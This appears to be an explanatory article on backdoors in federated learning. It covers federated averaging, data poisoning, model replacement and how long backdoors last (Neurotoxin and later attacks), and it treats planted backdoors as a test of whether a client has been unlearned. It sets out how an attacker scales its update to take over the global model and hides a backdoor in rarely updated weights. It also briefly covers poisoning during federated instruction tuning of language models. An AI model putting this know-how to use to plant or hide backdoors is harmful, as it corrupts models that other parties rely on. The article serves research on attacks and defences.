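# Backdoors in Federated Learning and Their Use to Test Whether a Client Has Been Unlearned

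## Federated averaging, backdoors and the removal of a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without moving the data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is good training material for a keyboard or an image classifier, but much of it is too private or too large to collect in one place.

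In federated averaging, the server never sees the clients' data, so a client can train its copy of the model to misbehave, and the misbehaviour may pass into the global model. When a client leaves, its contribution stays behind because the global model has already learned from it. Researchers now use hidden misbehaviours, or backdoors, to study how well a client's contribution can be removed. They plant a backdoor through one client, apply a method that is supposed to remove that client, and check how much of the backdoor remains.

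### One round of federated averaging

A neural network computes its answers from a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues used for handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current weights $w_t$. It picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches, works out for each batch which small change to the weights would lower the model's error, and makes that change. After one or more passes over its data it has weights of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns them. The server then takes a weighted average:

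$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the chosen clients, so $n_k/n$ is client $k$'s share of the round's data. The result $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model, from which the next round begins. Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, and after local training one weight equals 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 in their respective copies of the model. The server sets that weight to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.36.

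Because the shares add up to 1, the same rule can be written in terms of changes:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

The difference in brackets is the client's update. Whatever a single client puts into its update reaches the global model, shrunk by the factor $n_k/n$.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that some experiments weight clients by the size of their data while others count every client equally. With equal weighting, a malicious client gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has. In the hospital example, equal weighting would move the weight to 0.53 instead of 0.36, so the choice matters when comparing a client's influence across papers.

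Whether averaging the weights of two networks produces a good model can depend on the weights they started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on the second case, since all the clients in a round start from the same $w_t$.

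### Many devices or a few organisations

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings that both use averaging but differ in almost every other way. In one, called cross-device training, the population ranges from a million to ten billion phones. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server cannot address it individually. Early uses included Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards.

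In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. The server can identify each one, and usually all of them take part in every round. If clients hold equal amounts of data, one of five hospitals contributes 20% of the average in every round, while one of 1,000 phones taking part in a single round contributes 0.1% of that round's average.

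Trust also works differently when the clients are organisations. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning projects between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. All of them said that legal contracts govern the collaboration, with penalties for breaking the terms. Under a contract, the other members know whom to blame for a bad update, although the contract does not prevent one.

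In both settings the clients' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts; one hospital treats mostly children. Such data are non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. A model that suits one client can then be arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole. Researchers who work with public datasets have to create these differences themselves, commonly by dividing the examples among clients at random according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Small values of α give each client a lopsided mix of classes, and large values give all clients nearly the same mix. The choice of α varies from paper to paper and matters for removing a client, because the more a client's data resemble everyone else's, the less the model contains that could only have come from that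 client.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is learned behaviour that makes a model give an output an attacker has chosen, called the target label, whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a trigger can be simple. They trained a traffic-sign classifier on altered pictures, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

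The most important image example for client removal comes from *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022), which uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cars and trucks. One client stamped a 3 × 3 pixel pattern on most of its pictures and changed their labels to "truck". After ordinary federated averaging with the other clients, whose pictures were clean, the global model tended to classify any picture with the pattern as a truck.

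For text, the trigger can be a phrase that people write anyway. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a model that suggests the next word as someone types, with each of some 83,000 Reddit users as a client. One of their backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They call such backdoors semantic because nobody has to tamper with the input, whereas a pixel pattern works only if someone adds it to the picture. To make the backdoor survive averaging, they used model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update before sending it.

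The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high, since low clean accuracy attracts attention. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) tested a backdoor without federated learning. It made a model rate film reviews that mentioned the name Ed Wood as positive, with a success rate of 98%, while clean accuracy stayed at 91%, the same as for a model without the backdoor.

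Papers use different names for these two measures. Dao and colleagues call them "attack success rate" and "main task accuracy", while Halimi and colleagues call them "backdoor accuracy" and "clean accuracy". The term "backdoor accuracy" can mislead a reader who expects higher to be better, because it is a rate of wrong answers.

The test inputs also vary, which affects the measured attack success rate. A model that was never trained on the trigger will still sometimes output the target label. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the target label was "bird", and an attack that failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the test pictures were of birds. If the tester excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, a failed attack scores the model's ordinary rate of mistaking other things for birds. Either way, the baseline is above zero, and a success rate means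 little without it.

### Why remove a client, and what removal means

Client unlearning means changing a trained global model so that it behaves as if one client had never taken part. Papers on the subject most often cite a legal reason for it. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Federated Unlearning* that withdrawn consent is one of the grounds. The right has exceptions, for instance where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, counts erasure among the most frequently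 exercised GDPR rights.

Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, and regulators are to judge this case by case. If the original training broke the law, regulators might order the developer to retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* by the law firm CMS.

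Article 17 matches client unlearning less closely than the papers tend to suggest, because it gives the right to erasure to individuals. When the client is one person's phone, removing the client is nearly the same as erasing that person's data. When the client is a hospital, the right belongs to its patients, and a single patient's request concerns a few records out of thousands. A hospital that wants to withdraw entirely has to rely on its contract. Several of the researchers and developers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed stressed the value of guarantees that an organisation can opt out later.

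Security is another reason to remove a client, which may not want to leave. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that a model's owner will want to remove poisoned or merely faulty data after discovering them. Erasing a malicious client's contribution should also remove its backdoor.

Deleting the client's files does not remove its influence, because the model's weights stay the same. The server also cannot simply subtract the client's old updates, because other clients' later updates depend on them. Suppose that a hospital took part in round 1. Its update shifted the global model $w_2$, and all the other hospitals started round 2 from that shifted model, so their own updates differed from what they would otherwise have been. After a hundred rounds, the hospital has influenced everybody's updates. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues,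 2023) calls this knowledge permeation. Subtraction would be possible if the clients trained separately and the server merged their models just once, a design that Kuo and colleagues mention as a way to let clients opt out, but federated averaging as usually practised takes many rounds.

Continuing to train with only the remaining clients does not solve the problem either. Romandini and colleagues found that global models did significantly better on data from clients that had taken part in training, and that this advantage faded very slowly after a client left.

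The remaining clients are certain to remove a client's influence if they train a new model from scratch without that client. This retrained model cannot contain anything learned from the removed client's data, so it serves as the reference for every other method. However, retraining a keyboard model would take another 500 to 10,000 rounds for each request, and many of the phones that took part the first time will be out of reach. Hospitals are easier to call back, but they would have to use computing time and network traffic on a departure from which they gain nothing. Unlearning methods therefore start from the existing model and try to get close to the retrained one with less computation and communication.

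"Close" needs a definition, because training involves chance. The order of the batches is random, and so, often, is the choice of clients, so even two retrained models will have different weights. The comparison has to be between distributions, that is, between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce. Romandini and colleagues write the requirement as

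$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(w_{\text{unlearned}}),\, g(w_{\text{retrained}})\big) < \varepsilon$$

where $w_{\text{unlearned}}$ and $w_{\text{retrained}}$ are the weights of the two models and $g$ is any function that an observer might apply to the weights to extract information about the removed data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is a small number. For simple models it is sometimes possible to prove that a method meets a condition of this kind. Halimi and colleagues note that such proofs typically require a convex loss, roughly an error surface shaped like a single bowl. Deep neural networks have nothing of the sort, so for them researchers have to fall back on experiments.

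Testing whether a client has been unlearned is harder in practice than in a laboratory, where researchers can retrain a reference model without the client's data and compare the two models. Outside the laboratory, anyone who had the retrained model would use it and not need unlearning. The departing client and the server also have access to different information. The client has its own data and the global model, but not the other clients' updates, while the server may have the updates but has no access to the client's data.

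The obvious check is to test whether the model has become worse on the departed client's data, but this can fail even under laboratory conditions. Halimi and colleagues tried it with a client that held mostly mirror-image pictures. On CIFAR-10, the model retrained without that client's pictures still classified 71.14% of mirrored test pictures correctly, about the same share as for ordinary ones, and they dropped CIFAR-10 from that part of the study. A model can therefore perform well on a client's kind of data without any influence from that client, so this check cannot reliably show whether the influence is gone.

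## How one client plants a backdoor through averaging

A client can try to plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means training its copy of the model on examples that carry the trigger and the target label. This works very well when one party trains the whole model, as with the stop sign and the Post-it note. It usually fails in federated learning with many clients, because the server averages the poisoned copy with clean ones and training then continues.

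### Dilution and overwriting

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the averaging rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \in S_t} \left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the whole federation, including those not taking part in the round, and every client has equal weight. The server uses the global learning rate $\eta$ to control how far the global model moves in one round. If $m$ clients take part and the server sets $\eta = n/m$, the factor before the sum becomes $1/m$, and the new global model is the plain average of the $m$ copies. With a smaller $\eta$, the global model moves only part of the way towards that average.

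Suppose a federation has 100 clients, $\eta = 1$, and one weight in the global model is currently 0.50. The attacker trains on poisoned data and gets 0.58, a value at which the backdoor works. If the other clients don't change the weight, the server computes 0.50 + 0.08/100 = 0.5008, so the global model receives only a hundredth of the change the attacker needs.

To make the hundredths add up, the attacker has to repeat this over many rounds. If the server picks 10 of the 100 clients at random for each round, the attacker takes part in about one round in ten. In the other nine, the honest clients train on correctly labelled data, which moves the weight back towards 0.50 where those data affect it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the global model quickly lost a backdoor planted in this way. The attacker had to take part often, and even then it made slow progress. In some other forms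 of distributed training, the server applies each client's changes directly to the shared model, so the same poisoned data plant the backdoor at once.

Dilution also depends on the backdoor coming from a single client. If every client in a round moved a weight by the same small amount, a plain average would move by the full amount. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies this possibility in instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on examples of requests and good answers. The attacker slips poisoned examples into material that many honest clients use, without controlling any of the clients. The paper's hypothesis is that all their updates then contain the same faint backdoor signal, which accumulates in the average. Because many clients contribute to such a backdoor, removing any one of them would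 hardly affect it.

### Model replacement

An attacker that controls the training software on its device can choose the training data and also send the server any numbers it likes. In model replacement, it calculates which numbers will make the server's average equal the attacker's own model.

Call that model $X$. It is a copy of the current global model that the attacker has trained further, so that it has the backdoor and still does the ordinary task well. Write $a$ for the attacker, set the next global model equal to $X$, and separate the attacker's term from those of the honest clients:

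$$X = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^a - w_t\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in S_t,\, k \neq a}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

Multiplying by $n/\eta$ and solving for what the attacker must send gives

$$w_{t+1}^a = w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - w_t\right) - \sum_{k \in S_t,\, k \neq a}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

The attacker has $w_t$, because the server sent it, and it has $X$. It does not know the last sum, which depends on the honest clients' training. Near the end of training, however, the honest clients push the weights in different directions, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that these pushes roughly cancel. With the sum set to zero,

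$$w_{t+1}^a \approx w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - w_t\right)$$

So the attacker multiplies its update by $n/\eta$, which cancels the server's division by the same factor. In the example the factor is 100, so the attacker sends 0.50 + 100 × 0.08 = 8.50 instead of 0.58, and the server computes 0.50 + 8.00/100 = 0.58. The same happens to every other weight, so the global model becomes $X$ after a single round.

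Under plain averaging, $\eta = n/m$, so the scaling factor $n/\eta$ equals $m$, the number of clients averaged in the round. An attacker in a round of 1,000 phones therefore has to scale its update by 1,000, even if the population has millions of phones.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured the difference that scaling makes. They used 100 clients with 10 in each round, and eight triggers, each a differently shaped block of 24 pixels in the top left corner of the picture. A single attacker began only after the global model had converged. The figures are backdoor success rates, averaged over the eight triggers:

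| Dataset | One round, unscaled | One round, scaled by 100 | Every round for 200 rounds, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.35% | 98.94% | 97.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.69% | 99.82% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68% | 99.82% | 85.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 0.07% | 99.70% | 94.29% |

The rates after one unscaled round are so low that they are probably the model's ordinary mistakes. Two details are doubtful. The scaled results for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are identical for all eight triggers, which looks like a copying error. Also, with the global learning rate of 0.01 that the paper lists, the formula would give a factor well above 100. Despite these problems, the contrast on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet is large enough that it is still evidence that scaling matters, but the experiment is weaker evidence that $n/\eta$ is the right amount.

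### Where the calculation can go wrong

Honest changes rarely cancel completely, so an attacker that ignores them gets $X$ plus the step the honest clients would have caused by themselves. Suppose nine honest clients each lower the weight in the example by 0.02. With $\eta = 1$, the global weight ends up at 0.5782 instead of 0.58, which hardly matters. With $\eta = 10$, which is plain averaging when 10 of 100 clients take part, it ends up at 0.562, and the backdoor may be weaker.

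How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on when it is planted. Early in training, the clients are all learning common features, such as frequent words and basic shapes, so their updates agree and add up to a large step that overwrites the backdoor. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in early rounds soon disappeared from the global model, while those planted near convergence tended to last a long time. Clients cannot choose when the server picks them, but the server may still pick a malicious client near convergence because it cannot tell which clients are malicious.

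Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, repeated the derivation for a federation where all $N$ clients take part in every round, and reported that the honest clients' changes did not cancel out in their experiments. They replaced the exact factor $N$ with an adjustable one between 1 and $N$, which had to be higher when the clients' data were more alike. They do not say why, but a likely reason is that clients with similar data change the model in similar ways, so the attacker has more to overcome.

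The attacker also needs to know $n$ and $\eta$, or at least their ratio, to calculate the correct scaling factor, but can find a workable factor by trial and error without them. In the word-prediction task, where the correct factor was 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues still measured high backdoor success rates with smaller factors, and larger ones did not ruin the model's clean accuracy.

A more serious condition is that the server must accept the submission. A weight of 8.50 stands out when every other client sends something near 0.50, and a server that limits the size of updates would shrink it. Some servers cannot inspect individual updates because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects clients' privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Where the server can inspect updates, attackers can adapt to its anomaly detectors.

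Finally, $X$ has to be a good model, because if replacement works perfectly, everyone in the federation receives a model that one client trained last, on its own data. This does little damage when the clients' data are alike but can do a lot when they differ. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024) reports that scaling up a whole update could cause a sharp drop in clean accuracy, especially with non-IID data.

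Nguyen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which eight clients attacked a Tiny-ImageNet model one after another, ten rounds apart. Each client sent a scaled update in one round and had its own trigger and target label. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the last trigger had a success rate of 99.30% and the other seven had 0.00%. Clean accuracy was 0.50%, which is what a model with 200 classes would score if it gave the last attacker's target label to every picture, with or without the trigger. The high success rate therefore most likely resulted from a broken model, which nobody could have detected from the success rate alone.

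### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first described model replacement in 2018 and revised their experiments in 2019. For the image task in the later version, they divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.9. The server picked 10 clients at random for each round. The model was a small ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 2.7 million weights, and each honest client made two passes over its data.

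The attacker wanted the global model to classify certain cars as birds. The experiments used three kinds of car found among the existing pictures: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). In every batch of 64 pictures, the attacker replaced 20 with pictures of the chosen kind, so that its model kept training on the ordinary task while it learned the backdoor. The attacker also made more passes than the honest clients and took smaller steps, which kept $X$ close to the global model.

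The word-prediction experiment used posts from November 2017 by 83,293 Reddit users, with an average of 247 posts each. The server picked 100 of these users per round. The model was an LSTM, a type of network for sequences that was common before today's language models, with 10 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The attacker chose an opening and a last word, as in "pasta from Astoria is delicious", and trained its copy of the model only to predict that last word. The experiment used ten such sentences.

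In both tasks, one attacker in one round immediately raised the backdoor success rate to almost 100% without reducing clean accuracy. The success rate then declined over the following rounds, at a pace that varied by backdoor. Data poisoning in a single round did not plant the backdoor. A single attacker could also plant all ten sentences at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%. This lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the attacker had to send a larger update.

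The image results rest on very few pictures. The researchers held back three pictures of each kind of car for testing and rotated and cropped them to make 1,000 test inputs. A rate near 100% therefore means that the model misclassified many versions of the same three cars, which is weaker evidence than 1,000 different cars would be. They also gave cars of the chosen kind only to the attacker, so no honest client could train the model on the correct label. They report that the attack still succeeds without this restriction, but that the global model loses the backdoor faster. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) let honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the targeted task. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, this did not prevent the backdoor.

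The choice of $\eta$ in the image task also makes data poisoning look weaker than it would be elsewhere. With $\eta = 1$ and 10 of 100 clients in a round, each update had a weight of 1/100, compared with 1/10 under plain averaging. The word task does not have this problem because its $\eta$ of 800 is close to plain averaging.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared attackers that control a fixed share of the clients and attack whenever the server picks one of them. They averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker that controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one that controlled 20% and only poisoned their data. The first attacker had one client, which took part in about every tenth round, while the second had twenty, of which about two took part in each round.

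For word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the clients was enough for an average backdoor success rate of 50%, while data poisoning needed 2.5% of the clients. A 50% rate is high because the model predicts the next word correctly at most about 20% of the time in ordinary text. If the server picks clients at random, eight attackers among 83,293 users get into a round only about once in 100 rounds. The 50% average therefore depends partly on whether attackers happen to be picked and how long the backdoor then lasts, so it is a poor measure of how well any one attack worked.

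The published numbers for data poisoning in this task also disagree. The introduction to an early version of the paper compares 8 malicious clients with 4,000, and the later version's introduction compares 8 with 400. But the later version's results give 2.5% of 83,293 users, which is about 2,080. The abstract that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in the 2020 conference proceedings gives no number and states only that model replacement greatly outperforms poisoning the training data. The percentages are the safest to use because they accompany the measurements, and they put the advantage at about 250 to 1. Even the figure of 400 would make it 50 to 1.

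### Semantic triggers and pixel patterns

Green cars and sentences about pasta are semantic triggers, which anyone may set off unknowingly. An attacker using a pixel-pattern backdoor has to alter both the training data and each image it wants the model to misclassify.

In the early version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that a pixel-pattern backdoor gives an attacker nothing new, because anyone who can alter the picture can already turn it into an adversarial example, an input with small changes calculated to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A semantic backdoor, they argued, does add something, because it makes the model fail on unaltered pictures and sentences. The argument is reasonable but overlooks convenience. An adversarial example usually takes a fresh calculation, while a fixed pattern can be reused and can even be a sticker.

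They tested a pixel pattern anyway, with "bird" as the target label. The attacker stamped the pattern on 5 pictures in each batch of 64. Model replacement planted this backdoor too, while data poisoning left the success rate at the 10% baseline. But the attacker needed 20,000 clean pictures, compared with 640 for the cars. With fewer, its model overfitted and classified most pictures as birds, with or without the pattern. A client with an ordinary share of CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 20,000 pictures, so this attacker needed extra data from elsewhere.

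How hard a semantic backdoor is to plant depends on what the honest clients' data already contain. In the word task, one measure of difficulty is the length of the scaled update needed for a high success rate, meaning how far the attacker had to move all the weights taken together. Completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required an update of length 53.3. The length was 37.3 for "amazing", which is about a hundred times as common in the Reddit posts, and 89.5 for the rare "palatable". Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" before "delicious" reduced the length to 26.7. The model already tends to predict common words, and an unusual opening has few established continuations for the attacker to override. Among the car backdoors, striped walls worked better than green paint, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in the honest clients' pictures.

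The pixel pattern's weaknesses as an attack are advantages when the backdoor is planted to test whether a client has been removed. The tester can stamp the pattern on any test picture, which gives thousands of triggered inputs instead of variations on three cars. Honest clients are unlikely to have the pattern by chance, so the tester can trace the backdoor to the one client that has it.

### A federation of five organisations

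In a federation of five equal hospitals, each copy counts for a fifth of every average. In the example, plain data poisoning moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.516 in the first round, compared with only 0.5008 among 100 clients. The poisoned hospital takes part in every round. If the other four leave the weight alone, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the weight reaches about 0.554 after five rounds and 0.571 after ten. By then the backdoor is almost complete without any scaling.

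But if the other hospitals' data affected the weight, and their training returned it to 0.50 every time, the average would stay at 0.516 however long the attacker continued. Real networks are more complicated because their weights do not have separate targets, but the calculation shows that a trigger is much easier to plant when it never occurs in the honest clients' data, because their training does not undo the change.

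The last column of figures from Nguyen and colleagues supports this. Their attacker was one of ten clients, which gave it half the influence of one hospital in five, and it took part in every round without scaling. It still reached average success rates between 85.86% and 99.38%. On CIFAR-10, rates ranged from 74.06% to 91.04% depending on the shape of the trigger.

Even if the attacker did scale its update in such a federation, the factor under plain averaging would be only 5, so it would send 0.90 for the weight in the example instead of 8.50. The choice between data poisoning and model replacement decides whether an attack on a population of phones succeeds, but when the clients are a few organisations it mostly affects how quickly the attack works. Studies that use a backdoor to test client unlearning typically have five or ten clients, so the backdoor is similarly easy to plant.

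### Is model replacement realistic?

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* that model replacement is less realistic in practical systems because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over how the server aggregates updates, which a malicious client rarely has. They consider repeated data poisoning realistic because it requires neither.

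The reason they give is not convincing, because nothing in the derivation requires access to the server. The attacker has to control its own client and know $n/\eta$ roughly, and the experiments with different factors show how rough the estimate can be. Some studies grant the attacker more. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, assume full access to the server.

Better grounds for doubt are the size of the update, which a server can limit without any information about backdoors, and the time an attack takes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered the attacker's extra passes over its data negligible, because on their server one pass took 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and loading the model took 2 to 4 seconds. In the BackFed benchmark, which imitates real deployments more closely, Dao and colleagues found that malicious clients often need so much training time that a deadline set by the server could exclude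 them. Popular attacks and defences also performed worse there than earlier papers had claimed.

The server must also select the attacker's client. If a server picks 1,000 phones per round from a population of ten million, one compromised phone has about a 1% chance of taking part in 100 rounds. With 1,000 compromised phones, still only 0.01% of the population, one would take part about every ten rounds. An attacker could compromise that many phones by spreading malware, but the attack would then involve many clients instead of one.

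Repeated data poisoning, the alternative that Wehbi and colleagues prefer, requires less of each client than model replacement does, but it needs far more malicious clients. In their experiments, the server picked 40 of 300 clients for each round, and up to 30% of those taking part were malicious. Without any defence, the backdoor reached a 100% success rate on both traffic-sign datasets, although it took more than 20 rounds on the Belgian one. They note that a backdoor from only one client may gradually vanish. In a population of a million phones, the low end of the range that Avent and colleagues give for training across devices, 30% would be 300,000 phones.

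The objection has some force for phones, where the server can remove most of the attacker's advantage by limiting the size of updates, but little when the clients are a handful of organisations. A malicious hospital runs its own software, takes part in every round and does not need to scale up its updates. The main deterrent is that the other organisations know who it is and have a contract with it.

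In a test of client unlearning, the researchers run the server and all the clients and choose which client's data carry the trigger, so it hardly matters whether a real attacker could plant a backdoor this way. They have to decide whether this marked client should scale its updates. If it does, one round is enough to plant the backdoor, but the unlearning method then has to remove a client that briefly took over the whole model, which no ordinary client does. If the marked client only poisons its data, its updates have the same weight in the average as every other client's, and the test is closer to the departure of a real client.

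## How long the backdoor lasts and what the server can do

After a client plants a backdoor, the other clients continue to train the global model, which may weaken the backdoor. Precautions that the server applies to every update may also weaken it. Anyone who uses the backdoor to test client unlearning has to separate these effects from the effect of the unlearning method.

### Why a backdoor fades

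In the one-weight example, model replacement moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58. If each honest client's training returns it to 0.50, plain averaging removes the backdoor in the next round. A real backdoor involves many weights, and the honest clients use some of them more than others, so its success rate usually falls gradually.

The speed also depends on the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves towards the clients' average in each round. A rate of 1 is plain averaging. At a rate of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.572 after one round and about 0.538 after seven, and is still slightly above 0.50 after twenty. In their BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues found that a pixel-pattern backdoor took longer to plant and lasted longer afterwards when the rate was low, while a high rate sped up both learning and forgetting. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. Two papers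 can report very different lifetimes for the same backdoor because their servers use different rates.

The trigger also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Triggers that resemble the honest clients' data, such as the green cars, probably fade faster. One of the word-prediction backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested completed the common opening "like driving" with the fairly rare word "Jeep". It faded sooner than most of the others but still worked for more than 20 rounds.

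Backdoors triggered by unusual phrases probably last because few clients change the embeddings of the words in those phrases. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and they make up about 94% of the word model's weights. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own posts, so the embedding for "Astoria" would rarely change if few clients wrote about it.

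### A low reading can be temporary

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate dropped after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the error surface has more than one low region, so a model can leave a region where the backdoor works and later enter another. The other is that the attacker trained in small steps to keep its model close to the current global model. Most models near the attacker's lack the backdoor, and the honest clients, which take larger steps, soon move the global model to one of them. But the attack has also shifted the global model in the direction of the backdoor, so further training is likely to lead to a model that has it. The word-prediction backdoors did not show this drop.

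This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Whatever its cause, the rise makes a single measurement risky. If a tester had applied an unlearning method just after the attack and measured the success rate at its low point, the method would have appeared to work even if it had done nothing.

The drop and rise also complicates the usual measure of durability. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, define a backdoor's lifespan in words as the first round after the attack in which the success rate falls below a threshold, normally 50%. Their formula, however, gives the last round in which it is above the threshold:

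$$l = \max\{t \mid \alpha(\theta_t, \hat{D}) > \kappa\}$$

Here $t$ counts rounds after the attacker has left, $\theta_t$ is the global model, $\hat{D}$ is the set of triggered inputs, $\alpha$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the threshold. If the success rate falls steadily, the two definitions differ by only one round. If it is 80%, 40%, 70%, 60% and 30% in five successive rounds, the definition in words gives 2 and the formula gives 4. With a longer recovery, the gap could be dozens of rounds.

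A lifespan also depends on the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies triggers that fit their context, uses 25% instead of 50% and finds that persistence does not change in proportion to the threshold. It also finds that how much the success rate fluctuates after the attack depends on the server's aggregation rule and hardly at all on how the attacker behaved. A backdoor's success rate could level off well above zero, so a flat curve does not mean that the backdoor has gone.

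### Backdoors in rarely updated weights

Zhang and colleagues also use a single weight to explain why backdoors fade. In each round after the attack, honest clients have some chance of pushing the weight back. If that chance is 5%, the attacker's value has a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. If it is 0.5%, the chance of surviving fifty rounds is about 78%. A backdoor therefore lasts longer in weights that honest clients rarely change.

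Such weights exist because a small share of a network's weights accounts for most of the length of a typical honest update. Neurotoxin uses the previous round's update to predict which weights honest clients will change most, and keeps the backdoor out of them. Those weights are often useful for the backdoor too, so avoiding too many of them weakens the attack.

On a next-word task with Reddit posts, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Neurotoxin's advantage was greatest for common triggers. With a three-word trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 123. With a trigger of one common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted only 32 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 122, probably because honest clients constantly update the weights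 for common words.

Later attacks last even longer. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The new attack's success rate stayed high, while those of Neurotoxin and an ordinary pixel pattern gradually fell.

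These figures come from the attacks' inventors, and the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's official code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which tends to inflate the success rate. They also found that the backdoor's durability depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. When each client had its own data, as separate compromised phones would, the clients avoided different weights, so their combined update changed more of the weights that honest clients use.

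A marked client in an unlearning test has no reason to choose its weights this way. A more durable trigger would make natural fading less of a problem, but it would also put the backdoor in weights that hold little of an ordinary client's contribution.

### Clipping and noise

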